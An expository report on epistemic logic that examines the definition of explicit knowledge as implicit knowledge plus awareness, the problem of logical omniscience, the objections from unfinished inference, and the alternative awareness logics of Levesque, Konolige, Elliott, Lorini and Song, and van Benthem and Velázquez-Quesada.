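# Explicit Knowledge as Implicit Knowledge plus Awareness: The Definition, Its Counterexamples and the Alternatives

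## Knowledge in possible-worlds models and the problem of logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. It grew out of work by G. H. von Wright in the early 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and philosophers, computer scientists and economists now use it. Hintikka treated knowing something as having information that rules out every way in which it could be false. This idea has proved very useful, but it implies that anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. Since the 1980s, many logicians have dealt with this problem by separating *implicit knowledge*, which includes whatever follows from a person's information, from *explicit knowledge*, which a person has available when she reasons or answers a question. Explicit knowledge is usually defined as implicit knowledge plus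 *awareness*, roughly the ability to bring a proposition to mind, but this definition is still disputed.

### Worlds and accessibility

A possible world is a complete way things might be, at which every sentence of the language is either true or false. Sentences are built from atomic propositions, which have no inner structure in the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses two, p for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". Longer sentences get their truth values in the ordinary way, so ¬φ is true at a world when φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true when both φ and ψ are.

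In the encyclopedia's example, the agent, Zoe, cannot see the yard but has good hearing. The hen clucks all the time, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. Her hearing rules out any world without a hen, which leaves two. In a diagram, the left box, w, is the actual world, with a hen and no dog. The right box, v, has a hen and a dog. A line connects the boxes because Zoe would hear the same things in both, and each box has a loop back to itself because no world can be distinguished from itself.

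The lines and loops are the accessibility relation, written ~. It links two worlds when the agent's information does not tell them apart. Knowledge then has a one-line definition:

Iφ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from it.

For now we can read Iφ as "the agent knows φ". Zoe knows at w that there is a hen in the yard if and only if p is true at every world that a line from w leads to. One line leads to v and the other loops back to w, and p is true at both worlds, so Ip is true at w. Iq is false there because w has no dog, and I¬q is false there because v has one, so Zoe does not know whether there is a dog.

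### What an equivalence relation commits one to

In Zoe's drawing, the relation is reflexive (every world has a loop), symmetric (a line from one world to another also runs back) and transitive (if w has a line to v and v has a line to u, then w has a line to u). A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into cells, and each world has a line to every world in its own cell and to no others.

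Three principles follow from treating accessibility as an equivalence relation. First, whatever the agent knows is true, because the actual world is one of the accessible worlds. Second, if she knows φ at some world, then φ is true throughout that world's cell, so she knows φ at every world in the cell and therefore knows that she knows it. Third, if she does not know φ, then the cell contains a world where φ is false, so she does not know φ at any world in the cell and therefore knows that she does not know it. The second and third principles are called positive and negative introspection, and the logic of equivalence relations is called S5.

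Both introspection principles are disputed. Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, because he thought accessibility is not symmetric. On his view, a situation in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to her present one, but once she has learned more, the earlier situation is no longer an alternative for her. Many authors use S5 anyway. Kubono and Tojo (2025) base their account of explicit knowledge on it in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, leave the choice open because they consider it independent of their main concerns.

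### Logical omniscience

The trouble arises whichever properties one picks. Take any agent whose knowledge fits the definition above.

1. A tautology is true at every world, so it is true at every accessible world, and she knows it.
2. Suppose she knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ is true at every accessible world, and no world at all makes φ true and ψ false.
3. So ψ is true at every accessible world, and she knows ψ.

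If ψ follows from several premises, let φ be their conjunction. The same reasoning gives the formula I(φ → ψ) → (Iφ → Iψ), the principle that knowledge is closed under implication. These results do not depend on reflexivity, symmetry or transitivity, so they still hold if we give up introspection. An agent whose knowledge is closed in these ways is *logically omniscient*.

People don't know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose a tiler, Nora, has measured a floor and found it 9 metres by 12 with square corners. She knows Pythagoras's theorem and can do arithmetic. At every world where all of this holds, the diagonal is 15 metres, since 81 and 144 make 225. By the definition, she therefore knew the length of the diagonal as soon as she had measured the floor, before doing any calculation. The error is harmless here, because she can work out the length in a minute, but it is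 more serious when the consequences are harder to derive. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (a short list of basic facts about the whole numbers, with a rule for induction) should thereby know all its theorems.

Hintikka saw the problem from the start. He wrote that one may not infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He first responded by changing the vocabulary. If q follows from what someone knows, then denying q is "indefensible" for that person, and the logic describes what is defensible. Few philosophers liked this, and critics objected that "indefensible" describes a fault in a proposition when the shortfall is in the thinker's capacities.

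Something close to his idea survived, though. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada hold that the operator defined by accessibility describes the information implicit in the agent's situation, not knowledge in the everyday sense, which is why the letter is I. Information in this sense has the closure property. On this reading the three-line proof is not a problem, but we still need an account of the other kind of knowledge, the kind Nora gets by doing the sum.

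Parikh objects to starting with a logic that yields omniscience and then adjusting it. He argues that this leaves open what anyone is trying to model, since a theory of knowledge needs some way of measuring what a person knows. He measures it by the person's choices, including the choice to answer yes or no to a question. His objection is strong against a purely formal fix but weaker against an account that ties explicit knowledge to answering and acting, and Kubono and Tojo's main example is a yes-or-no exam question.

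How much the idealisation matters depends on the application. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security, which requires reasoning about adversaries who cannot factor a large number. The factors follow logically from the number, so a logically omniscient adversary would already know them, and secrets that depend on the difficulty of factoring would not be safe. The paper compares four remedies: listing the sentences an agent knows, adding awareness, equating knowledge with what some algorithm can answer, and admitting "impossible" worlds where the laws of logic fail.

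### Not having it in mind, and not having worked it out

Nora can fall short in two quite different ways. Perhaps the diagonal has never crossed her mind, because she is laying tiles parallel to the walls and has no use for it. Or perhaps her assistant asks whether the diagonal is 15 metres, and she has the question, the measurements and the theorem all in view and simply has not done the sum yet. The definition above misdescribes her both times, but for different reasons, and curing one shortfall need not cure the other. (Zoe's ignorance about the dog is a different matter again. She has the question in mind, and no amount of thinking would settle it. She lacks information, which is what accessibility represents.)

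A person can be unable to entertain a proposition without any failure of reasoning. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France (p), but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". The sentence p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) is true at exactly the worlds where p is, so on any analysis that uses only worlds, William must have known both p and p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) or neither. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, makes explicit that the problem does not depend on reasoning ability. Suppose an agent believes φ and cannot entertain ψ. The sentence φ ∨ ψ is true at every world he considers possible. Even if he had perfect logic, unlimited memory and unlimited time, it would be wrong to say he believes φ ∨ ψ, because that belief requires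 a distinction he cannot make.

People also fall short of logical omniscience when they are aware of the question. Parikh's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it was true, and he remarks that this was surely not for lack of awareness; number theorists had been thinking about it for centuries. A simpler example, which he takes from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, is the bat and ball puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Because they answered quickly, the results don't show that they could not have found the answer, but they do show people failing to draw a two-step conclusion with both premises on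 the page in front of them.

Standard epistemic logic cannot represent the first kind of failure because it assumes that all the atomic propositions in the model are available to the agent. Schipper's (2014) handbook survey, *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. To represent it, a model needs something besides accessibility, commonly an *awareness set* of the atomic propositions the agent is aware of at a given world. She is aware of a sentence when she is aware of every atomic proposition in it.

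When awareness is built from atoms, an agent is aware of φ exactly when he is aware of ¬φ, so being aware of a sentence doesn't imply judging it true or false. Awareness also places no limit on a sentence's complexity. Elliott's agent is aware of the almost infinitely long sentence "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes…" provided he can represent the two people and the relation of believing, even if thinking the sentence through would take more neurons than a skull can hold. This sort of awareness is therefore, by design, a poor tool for modelling failures to reason. Kubono and Tojo, for instance, exclude the chess player who knows the rules perfectly but misses a checkmate on the board, a failure they attribute to the size of the search.

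The word "awareness" is ambiguous. To be aware *that* it is raining is to know or accept that it is raining, but one can be aware *of* the possibility of rain without having any opinion about it. *Awareness of and awareness that* (Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada, 2020) presents a logic with a separate operator for each. In its example, someone trying to prove a theorem has accepted the hypotheses and is aware of the conclusion but does not yet accept it. On their account, a person can also be aware that something is true without currently being aware of it, because she accepted it and then moved on to another topic. Here "awareness" by itself always means awareness *of*.

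Elliott finds four senses of "awareness" in the early literature and adopts the weakest, in which a person is aware of whatever she has the concepts to entertain, whether or not she is thinking about it. Kubono and Tojo also describe awareness as being able to refer to a proposition or entertain it. But their example, in which a woman reading a cookbook knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it, concerns attention. In Elliott's sense, she is aware of the colour the whole time. The formal models allow both readings, because a set of atomic propositions can stand for the concepts a person has or for what she is attending to now. When an example depends on what someone is aware of, it helps to check which reading is meant.

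### Notation

In Kubono and Tojo's notation, Iφ means that the agent knows φ implicitly, in the sense defined by accessible worlds. Aφ means that she is aware of φ. Eφ means that she knows φ explicitly, so she can use it now to reason and answer questions.

Other authors use L, B, K, X, Ex or a box, and the same letter can mean different things in different papers. K is implicit knowledge for van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada but explicit knowledge for Halpern and Pucella, and E in van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's paper means only that the agent entertains a sentence. This report replaces all of these with I, A or E according to their meaning. Some of the works concern belief, which may be false, rather than knowledge, and the report notes the difference where an argument depends on it. I and A now have definitions in terms of worlds and awareness sets, but E so far has only a description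 in words.

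## The conjunctive definition: explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness

The distinction between explicit and implicit belief entered epistemic logic from computer science. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) addressed knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that a program can reason with. Anyone who builds such a system needs to describe both the facts it stores and what follows from them, and Hintikka's logic describes only what follows. Levesque proposed a separate logic for explicit belief, which would also be easier to compute with, and closed only implicit belief under logical consequence.

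### Levesque's situations

Levesque used situations in place of possible worlds. A situation can support the truth of an atomic proposition, or its falsity, or neither, or both. It is partial if it leaves some proposition undecided and incoherent if it makes some proposition both true and false. An agent explicitly believes φ when every situation she allows for supports the truth of φ. She implicitly believes φ when φ is true at every ordinary possible world that fits one of those situations.

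Omniscience then fails for explicit belief in several ways. A situation that leaves p undecided supports neither p nor ¬p, so an agent who allows for it does not explicitly believe p ∨ ¬p. Closure under known implication also fails. Suppose p is both true and false in a situation and q is undecided. The situation supports p, and because it supports ¬p, it also supports ¬p ∨ q, which is equivalent to p → q. But it does not support q, so an agent whose situations are all like this explicitly believes p and p → q without explicitly believing q. She also explicitly believes p ∧ ¬p.

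Partial situations give a natural account of unawareness. Suppose an agent is aware of p when she explicitly believes p ∨ ¬p, which means that none of her situations leaves p undecided. Then she explicitly believes every propositional tautology whose atoms she is aware of. So in Levesque's logic, an agent fails to explicitly believe a tautology only because she is unaware of some atom in it.

Incoherent situations are harder to accept. Nora has the measurements and the theorem in view but has not done the sum. That is no reason to think she considers it possible that the floor both is and isn't 9 metres wide, yet such a logic can represent her only by supposing that she does. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove the point in *Reasoning About Knowledge* for a closely related logic, in which an agent who knows φ and φ → ψ, and knows that her situation is coherent with respect to φ, also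 knows ψ. Levesque's logic was also limited to one agent and could not represent beliefs about beliefs.

### An awareness function and a definition

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the link between unawareness and missing beliefs but did without incoherent situations. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) presented three logics. The first extends Levesque's to several agents, who can have beliefs about each other's beliefs and can be unaware of atomic propositions. The second, the logic of general awareness, is the source of the conjunctive definition. The third treats an agent as a society of minds whose beliefs may contradict each other. The 1988 journal version, which some bibliographies date to 1987, gives the details, and the 1995 textbook restates the logic of general awareness for knowledge.

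A model in this logic is a possible-worlds model with one addition. Besides the worlds, the accessibility relation and the truth values of the atomic propositions, there is an awareness function, which assigns to each world a set of sentences. The truth clause for I stays as it was, and the other two operators get these:

- Aφ is true at w exactly when φ is in the set that the awareness function assigns to w.
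- Eφ is true at w exactly when Iφ and Aφ are both true at w.

The last clause makes Eφ ↔ (Iφ ∧ Aφ) *valid*, that is, true at every world of every model. Adding this equivalence to the usual axioms for I is enough to axiomatise the logic.

The equivalence combines two claims. The first is that explicit knowledge requires awareness. Fagin and colleagues argue for this with the example of someone who has never heard of SIMMs, a kind of memory module, and is puzzled when asked whether he knows that their price is falling. They also suggest that "He doesn't even know that he doesn't know p" often means that he isn't even aware that he doesn't know p. The second claim is that implicit knowledge and awareness together are enough for explicit knowledge. The SIMM example doesn't support this claim, because it only concerns someone who lacks awareness. The textbook gives no separate argument for it,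 and the later objections are to this half of the definition.

### The cook and her phone

Kubono and Tojo's woman with the cookbook makes a convenient model. Suppose that her phone is black (b), that the recipe calls for garlic (g), and that there is cream in the fridge (c). She has just read the line about garlic and is wondering whether she has any cream. Her information leaves two worlds open: the actual world w, where b, g and c are all true, and v, where b and g are true and c is false. Worlds where the phone is some other colour are not accessible, since she knows perfectly well what colour it is. At both w and v, she is aware of exactly the sentences built from g and c. At w we get:

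| Sentence | Implicitly known | Aware of it | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | yes | yes | yes |
| b | yes | no | no |
| c | no | yes | no |
| c ∨ ¬c | yes | yes | yes |
| b ∨ ¬b | yes | no | no |
| g ∨ b | yes | no | no |

If she now opens the fridge, v stops being accessible, and she comes to know c both implicitly and explicitly. If a friend instead asks what colour her phone is, the same worlds stay accessible, but her awareness set grows from {g, c} to {b, g, c}, and Eb becomes true. The model therefore separates finding something out from being reminded of it, which a model with accessibility alone can't do.

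The cook example also shows why negative introspection fails for explicit knowledge, even though accessibility here is an equivalence relation. Before the friend asks, ¬Eb is true at both worlds, so the cook implicitly knows that she does not explicitly know the colour. But she is unaware of b, and therefore of ¬Eb, so she does not explicitly know ¬Eb. By contrast, she is aware of the question of whether there is any cream, and she explicitly knows that she doesn't know the answer.

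### Which forms of omniscience go

If we put no restrictions on the awareness function, explicit knowledge has none of these properties. An agent need not explicitly know p ∨ ¬p, because the sentence may be missing from her awareness set. She can explicitly know p and p → q without explicitly knowing q, because her set may include the first two sentences but not the third. She can even explicitly know p ∧ q without explicitly knowing q ∧ p.

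The last case is stranger, but Fagin and colleagues apply it to programs. A program that works through a disjunction from left to right may quickly find that φ is true and so settle φ ∨ ψ, yet get stuck on ψ when given ψ ∨ φ. Order also matters for people, who do needless work if they multiply the numbers from one to nine before multiplying by zero. Schipper suggests treating a page of search results as a conjunction whose order matters, to model people who stop at the first satisfactory result and remain unaware of better ones further down. He thinks nobody has explored this application.

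Halpern and Pucella make the extent of this freedom precise. For any finite list of sentences, even a contradictory one, there is an awareness model in which the agent explicitly knows exactly the sentences on the list. The construction uses a degenerate case, an agent with no accessible worlds. This agent implicitly knows every sentence because there is no accessible world where any sentence fails, and the awareness function then restricts its explicit knowledge to the list. If accessibility is an equivalence relation, as it usually is for knowledge, this construction is unavailable. Even then, the only law for E on its own, apart from propositional logic, is that whatever an agent explicitly knows is true. So the general definition constrains explicit knowledge very little, and any further constraints have to come from conditions on awareness.

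Introspection illustrates this. Fagin and colleagues point out that, even with an equivalence relation, an agent can explicitly know φ and be aware that she does without explicitly knowing that she knows it. Suppose p is true at both w and v and the agent can't tell them apart, but she is aware of p only at w. Then Ep is true at w and false at v, so at w she does not even implicitly know that she explicitly knows p. Ruling this out requires that an agent be aware of the same sentences at all the worlds she can't distinguish. The cook's model satisfies this condition.

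### Which forms come back

The condition with the largest effect is that an agent who is aware of a sentence is also aware of every sentence it contains, so that awareness of φ → ψ brings awareness of φ and of ψ. Suppose she explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ. Then she implicitly knows both, and since I is closed under known implication, she implicitly knows ψ. She is also aware of ψ, because she is aware of φ → ψ. She therefore explicitly knows ψ, which restores one of the main forms of omniscience.

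Fagin and colleagues remark that a seemingly innocuous assumption, that an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts, has a powerful effect. They add that the framework therefore can't model some natural combinations, such as this kind of awareness together with explicit knowledge that isn't closed under known implication. A weaker condition avoids the result. If we require only that an agent aware of a conjunction is also aware of each conjunct, an agent can still be aware of just p and p → q, and so can explicitly know both without explicitly knowing q.

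When awareness is built from atoms, the agent is still omniscient within her own vocabulary. She explicitly knows everything that follows from her implicit knowledge, provided that she is aware of every atomic proposition in it. In particular, she explicitly knows every tautology she is aware of. The cook explicitly knows every consequence of her information that can be stated in terms of garlic and cream, however long the proof. Likewise, Nora counts as explicitly knowing that the diagonal is 15 metres once her assistant has asked about it, even though she has not yet done the sum. The objection from unfinished inference starts from this case.

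### Awareness of the conclusion is enough

Whatever conditions we place on awareness, one principle holds in every model of the logic:

Iφ ∧ I(φ → ψ) → (Aψ → Eψ)

The proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose that Iφ, I(φ → ψ) and Aψ are all true at w.
2. Since I is closed under known implication, Iψ is true at w.
3. Aψ is true at w by assumption, so Eψ is true at w by the definition of E.

No step uses Aφ or A(φ → ψ), so the agent may be unaware of the premise φ and still explicitly know ψ as soon as she becomes aware of ψ.

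The textbook has a milder version of the principle, in which the agent *explicitly* knows φ and φ → ψ and is aware of ψ. Fagin and colleagues read it as saying that you will explicitly know what follows from your explicit knowledge, provided you are aware of it. That sounds reasonable for a good reasoner who has both premises in mind. But the proof needs only implicit knowledge of the premises. Since Eφ implies Iφ, the milder version is a special case of the principle above, and it doesn't show that the conclusion holds even when the agent is unaware of the premises.

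The definition ignores how an agent came to know something. Suppose one agent has learned p and, separately, q, while another has learned p and p → q and has no independent evidence for q. Both are left with the same accessible worlds, those where p and q are both true. Now suppose that both are aware of q but neither has p in mind. By the definition, both explicitly know q. This seems right for the first agent, who learned q directly, but the second can reach q only through p, which is not available to her. The definition can't distinguish them because Eq depends only on which worlds are accessible and which sentences the agent is aware of, and the two agents are alike in both respects.

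Implicit knowledge contains everything that follows from explicit knowledge, as Fagin and colleagues note, but it may contain more. The second agent explicitly knows q, and her implicit knowledge includes p, which does not follow from anything she explicitly knows. Because the definition starts from all of her information, she can explicitly know, under the definition, conclusions that rest on information she can't access.

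Some later logicians start from explicit belief instead. In Elliott's model, an agent has to be aware of each of his explicit beliefs, and the information they carry is whatever they jointly entail. The consequences that the agent is also aware of are his *narrow* implicit beliefs. So Elliott also conjoins what follows from a body of information with awareness, but the result is a kind of implicit belief, and explicit belief need not be closed under anything except logical equivalence. Because the information comes from beliefs the agent is aware of, no conclusion rests on a premise he is unaware of. Elliott thinks narrow implicit belief is the notion that matters for rationality. We can criticise someone for failing to act on information he could have worked out by thinking, but not if he lacked the concepts to do so.

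Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, give each agent a belief base, the set of sentences the agent explicitly believes, and compute the agent's awareness and implicit beliefs from it. The agent is aware of the atomic propositions that occur in the base, and implicitly believes whatever is true at every state where the whole base is true. Someone whose base contains just p and p → q is aware of q and implicitly believes it, but does not explicitly believe it, because q isn't in the base. On this account, implicit belief and awareness are both necessary for explicit belief, but together they are not sufficient.

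### What "aware" has to mean

How worrying the principle is depends on what awareness means, and Fagin and Halpern deliberately left this open. Their textbook gives three possible readings of Aφ: the agent is familiar with all the propositions mentioned in φ, she can figure out whether φ is true, or she can compute whether φ is true within a certain time.

On the time-limited reading, being aware of ψ means being able to compute its truth value within ten seconds. An agent who is aware of ψ must then have some way of working out its truth value, which presumably includes access to the premises she needs, so it is hardly surprising that Iψ and Aψ suffice for Eψ. This reading also gives a sensible account of people who haven't yet drawn an inference, since they don't count as aware of the conclusion. However, it conflicts with the condition that awareness of a formula requires awareness of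 its parts, because one can see at once that φ ∨ ¬φ is true without being able to work out whether φ is.

This reading leaves awareness to explain nearly everything about when information is available to someone for reasoning and answering. It is available when she can work it out in time, and the possible worlds only ensure that her information supports her answer. One might as well define explicit knowledge by the procedure she uses, which is the algorithmic remedy that Halpern and Pucella discuss alongside awareness. The reading also departs a long way from the ordinary meaning of "aware", since number theorists have long been aware of Goldbach's conjecture without being able to settle it.

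On the first reading, where awareness is familiarity with the terms, it is natural to define awareness of a formula as awareness of its atoms. Lorini and Song call this propositional awareness and contrast it with general awareness, on which someone can be aware of p ∧ q without being aware of p ∨ q. Propositional awareness is simple and independent of reasoning, and it comes closest to the everyday idea of having heard of something. But an agent who is aware of ψ in this sense can merely entertain it, and may have no way of getting to ψ from her information. The conjunctive definition still counts her as explicitly knowing ψ if she implicitly knows it.

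Even the step from atoms to sentences is open to question. Schipper says that the condition "is not completely innocent", and asks whether unawareness is sometimes a failure to connect thoughts that one can have separately. Someone might be able to think about each atomic proposition but not about a very complicated sentence that joins them. Elliott defends the condition for the sense of "awareness" he prefers, the ability to entertain a proposition in principle, because anyone who can represent φ and can represent ψ has the capacity to represent both at once, even if he never does. He sees no strong reason to accept it for attention, since attending to φ and attending to ψ doesn't guarantee attending to their conjunction unless we idealise heavily.

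This affects the cook, whose case requires awareness to mean attention. In the model, she is aware of every sentence built from g and c, including sentences that would take a year to read, so the closure of awareness under ¬ and ∧ is an idealisation in her case.

Schipper explains why different fields model awareness differently. Computer scientists wanted to model limited reasoners of all kinds, so they had reason to stay neutral about what awareness is. Economists wanted agents who lack a concept but make no mistakes with the concepts they have, so they built awareness from atoms. They usually also assume that agents know what they are aware of. Schipper reports that the economists' own models, which look quite different, are equivalent to the subclass of Fagin and Halpern's models that meets these conditions.

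### Why the definition became standard, and a defence of it

That equivalence partly explains why the conjunctive definition spread. It gave two fields a common reference point, and economists who disliked sets of sentences could still compare their models with the definition. The definition also leaves the theory of accessibility untouched, so all the existing results about I still hold, and Fagin and colleagues report that adding A and E does not make it harder to decide whether a sentence is valid. Users can choose how to interpret awareness, so the same three clauses apply to a program that runs out of time and to a buyer who has never heard of a lawsuit.

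The buyer comes from an example that Schipper works through. A firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit (ℓ) that would lower the price by $20, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation (n) that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the event the other is considering, and neither knows whether their own will happen. The model has four worlds, one for each combination of ℓ and n, and neither person can tell any of them apart. The owner's awareness set is {ℓ} in every world, and the buyer's is {n}.

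At all four worlds the buyer is unaware of ℓ, so the owner implicitly knows this. The sentence "the buyer is unaware of ℓ" contains no atomic proposition except ℓ, so the owner is aware of it and therefore explicitly knows it. By the same reasoning, the buyer explicitly knows that the owner is unaware of n. The definition covers these cases without any additions, whereas Levesque's logic could not represent them because it could not express attitudes about other people's attitudes.

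A sensible owner in this example might suspect that the buyer has thought of something he hasn't, but no sentence built from ℓ alone expresses this. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) extended the logic with quantifiers, so that an agent can explicitly know that there is some fact he is unaware of. That version could not represent an agent who is unsure whether he is aware of everything, and *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) changed the models to allow for one. Such extensions also helped make the definition standard, because they took the basic logic as their starting point.

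Most of these advantages are formal and don't show that the definition is right about knowledge. Fernández-Fernández (2019), in *Awareness Logic*, defends the definition on philosophical grounds. She argues that of all the solutions to the problem of omniscience, awareness logic is the one that matches our common-sense intuitions about how human knowledge works. She treats implicit knowledge as an idealisation and calls only explicit knowledge "real knowledge".

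She supports this by comparing the definition with epistemic internalism, the view that a believer must have access to whatever justifies her belief. In the version she takes from B. J. C. Madison, a person must be at least potentially aware that each thing contributing to the justification of her belief does so. To translate this into logic, she replaces the justification of φ with a *knowledge basis*, a set of implicitly known propositions from which φ follows. An agent then explicitly knows φ if and only if the agent is aware of every proposition in the basis or, on an alternative version, of at least one.

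This differs from the conjunctive definition, which requires a person to be aware only of the conclusion, whereas an internalist cares whether she is aware of her grounds. Fernández-Fernández presents the new condition as a restriction to those explicitly known propositions that the agent can also justify. As she states it, it isn't quite that, because it doesn't require awareness of the known proposition itself. Elliott's agent, who cannot entertain ψ, would therefore count as explicitly knowing φ ∨ ψ on the basis of φ, which the awareness requirement was supposed to prevent. The missing clause is easy to restore.

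Specifying which basis counts is harder. Every proposition follows from itself, so if φ is implicitly known, the set containing only φ is a basis for φ. If any basis will do, an agent who is aware of φ is aware of everything in that basis, and the stricter condition is equivalent to the conjunctive definition. To be stricter, the condition has to fix the basis by something other than logical consequence, such as how the agent arrived at φ. But accessible worlds and an awareness set don't represent that, as the earlier example of two agents who arrived at q by different routes showed.

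## The objection from unfinished inference and the repairs it prompted

Under the conjunctive definition, Nora explicitly knows the diagonal as soon as her assistant asks about it, although she hasn't calculated it yet. If explicit knowledge is what she can use now to answer a question, that is wrong, because she can truthfully say only that she'll know in a minute.

In a missing-inference case like this one, the agent is aware of the conclusion and of every premise but has not drawn the inference. Fagin and Halpern recognized such cases. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, lists the four reasons they gave why people fall short of omniscience. A person may lack a concept, or lack the time or computing power to work something out. She may not know a rule of inference, such as the one that leads from φ → ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ. Or she may fail to put together beliefs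 she formed in different contexts, like someone who denies any racial prejudice in an academic debate and acts on it elsewhere. Of these, only the lack of time applies to Nora.

With Fagin and Halpern's general awareness function, we can get the right result for Nora by leaving "the diagonal is 15 metres" out of her awareness set. Reichgelt found this counter-intuitive, because it would make someone aware of φ → χ but unaware of its component χ. It is even less natural in Nora's case, since her assistant has just said the sentence aloud. The omission makes sense on the time-limited reading of "aware", but logicians who wanted to keep the word's ordinary meaning had to change something else.

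### Stored sentences and rules

Kurt Konolige presented *What Awareness Isn't: A Sentential View of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1986) at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in Monterey. On a sentential view, to believe something is to store a sentence or be able to derive it from stored sentences. Konolige had already developed such a theory, with robots in mind, in *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). In this theory, an agent starts with some beliefs in an internal language and has a process for deriving some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences.

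Reichgelt describes the model as a *base set* of sentences and a set of inference rules. The agent believes exactly the sentences she can derive from the base set with those rules. The rules need not be complete, so an agent who has never learned modus tollens can believe φ → ψ and ¬ψ without believing ¬φ. The base set may even be inconsistent, and the agent may still not believe everything if she lacks the rules to derive it. If the rules are complete, the principles of ordinary epistemic logic hold again, including logical omniscience.

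This does not help with Nora's case, because she has all the rules she needs. In the model, an agent believes everything the rules would eventually yield, however long that takes, so Nora believes that the diagonal is 15 metres before she starts on the sum. Konolige sketched a remedy that gives every sentence a cost, the number of rule applications needed to reach it. If φ has cost k and φ → χ has cost l, then χ has cost k + l + 1, and an agent believes only sentences whose cost is under some limit. Reichgelt pointed out that Konolige joined the cost to the sentence with an "and", so an agent who can infer the parts of a conjunction can drop the cost and keep the sentence. Reichgelt's version makes cost a relation between a number and the name of a sentence. This solves the problem but needs many more axioms, perhaps so many that a program using them would be too slow.

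Even a working limit only roughly fits the case. With a limit of ten steps, Nora believes every conclusion nine steps away, including those she hasn't begun to work out. But her answer to her assistant depends on whether she has actually taken the steps, which a limit on possible steps doesn't represent.

### A conclusion one is pondering

Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada keep possible worlds and a definition of explicit knowledge, but they write that explicit knowledge may be "sui generis", meaning that it cannot be reduced to implicit knowledge and awareness. Someone can be thinking about φ and know it implicitly, yet still fail to see that it is true. In their example, the person is pondering a conclusion that follows from premises whose truth she is aware of. They describe this missing-inference case as a drawback of their own approach.

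Their definition differs slightly from Fagin and Halpern's. In place of Iφ ∧ Aφ they use I(φ ∧ Aφ), so that at every accessible world φ is true and the agent is aware of it. Since I distributes over "and", this is the same as Iφ ∧ IAφ. The two definitions therefore differ only where Aφ and IAφ differ, that is, where an agent is aware of φ without implicitly knowing that she is, or the other way round. Two conditions make the difference disappear:

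1. An agent who is aware of a sentence at some world is aware of it at every world accessible from there. Then Aφ implies IAφ. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada call this weak introspection.
2. Accessibility is reflexive. Then IAφ implies Aφ, because the actual world is one of the accessible ones.

If the first condition fails, the variant is stricter. In the odd case from the last section, an agent explicitly knew p without even implicitly knowing that she did. Under the variant, she doesn't explicitly know p, because she is unaware of p at some accessible world. If the second condition fails, as it can for belief, the variant may be looser. If v is the only world accessible from w, and an agent is aware of p at v but not at w, she can count as explicitly believing p at w while being unaware of it there.

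Neither difference matters for Nora. At every world that her information leaves open, the diagonal is 15 metres and she is wondering about it, so she has explicit knowledge of the answer under both definitions. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada mention another candidate that appeals to them, Iφ ∧ AIφ, which requires the agent to be aware of her implicit knowledge and not just of φ. When awareness is built from atoms, this is equivalent to the original definition, since φ and Iφ contain the same atoms. When awareness sets are arbitrary lists of sentences, it is a new condition, but Nora could meet it just by asking herself whether her information settles the question.

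One reason to keep a definition, even though explicit knowledge may not be definable, is that we can apply it again each time someone's knowledge changes. The two authors had earlier treated explicit knowledge as primitive, with a list of explicitly known sentences at each world. Suppose someone explicitly knows that she doesn't know p, and then learns p. The old entry on her list is now false. The two authors could avoid this problem only by restricting the lasting entries to plain facts.

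### Considering as an action

Changes are what interest them most. In their view, the debate about whether knowledge is closed under implication has missed the point, which is what agents have to *do* to make implicit knowledge explicit. In the formula E(φ → ψ) → (Eφ → Eψ) they see a gap before the last Eψ, and an action belongs in it. They define three:

- To *consider* χ is to add χ to the awareness set at every world.
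- To *neglect* χ is to remove it from every awareness set.
- To *observe* χ *implicitly* is to delete the worlds where χ is false, leaving awareness as it was.

An ordinary conscious observation is an implicit observation followed by considering what was observed. When the cook opened her fridge, she made an implicit observation of the cream, which she already had in mind. When her friend asked about her phone, she considered its colour. If [+φ] means "after the agent considers φ", then Iφ → [+φ]Eφ provably holds for every sentence φ. So if an agent explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ, she implicitly knows ψ, and she will explicitly know ψ once she considers it.

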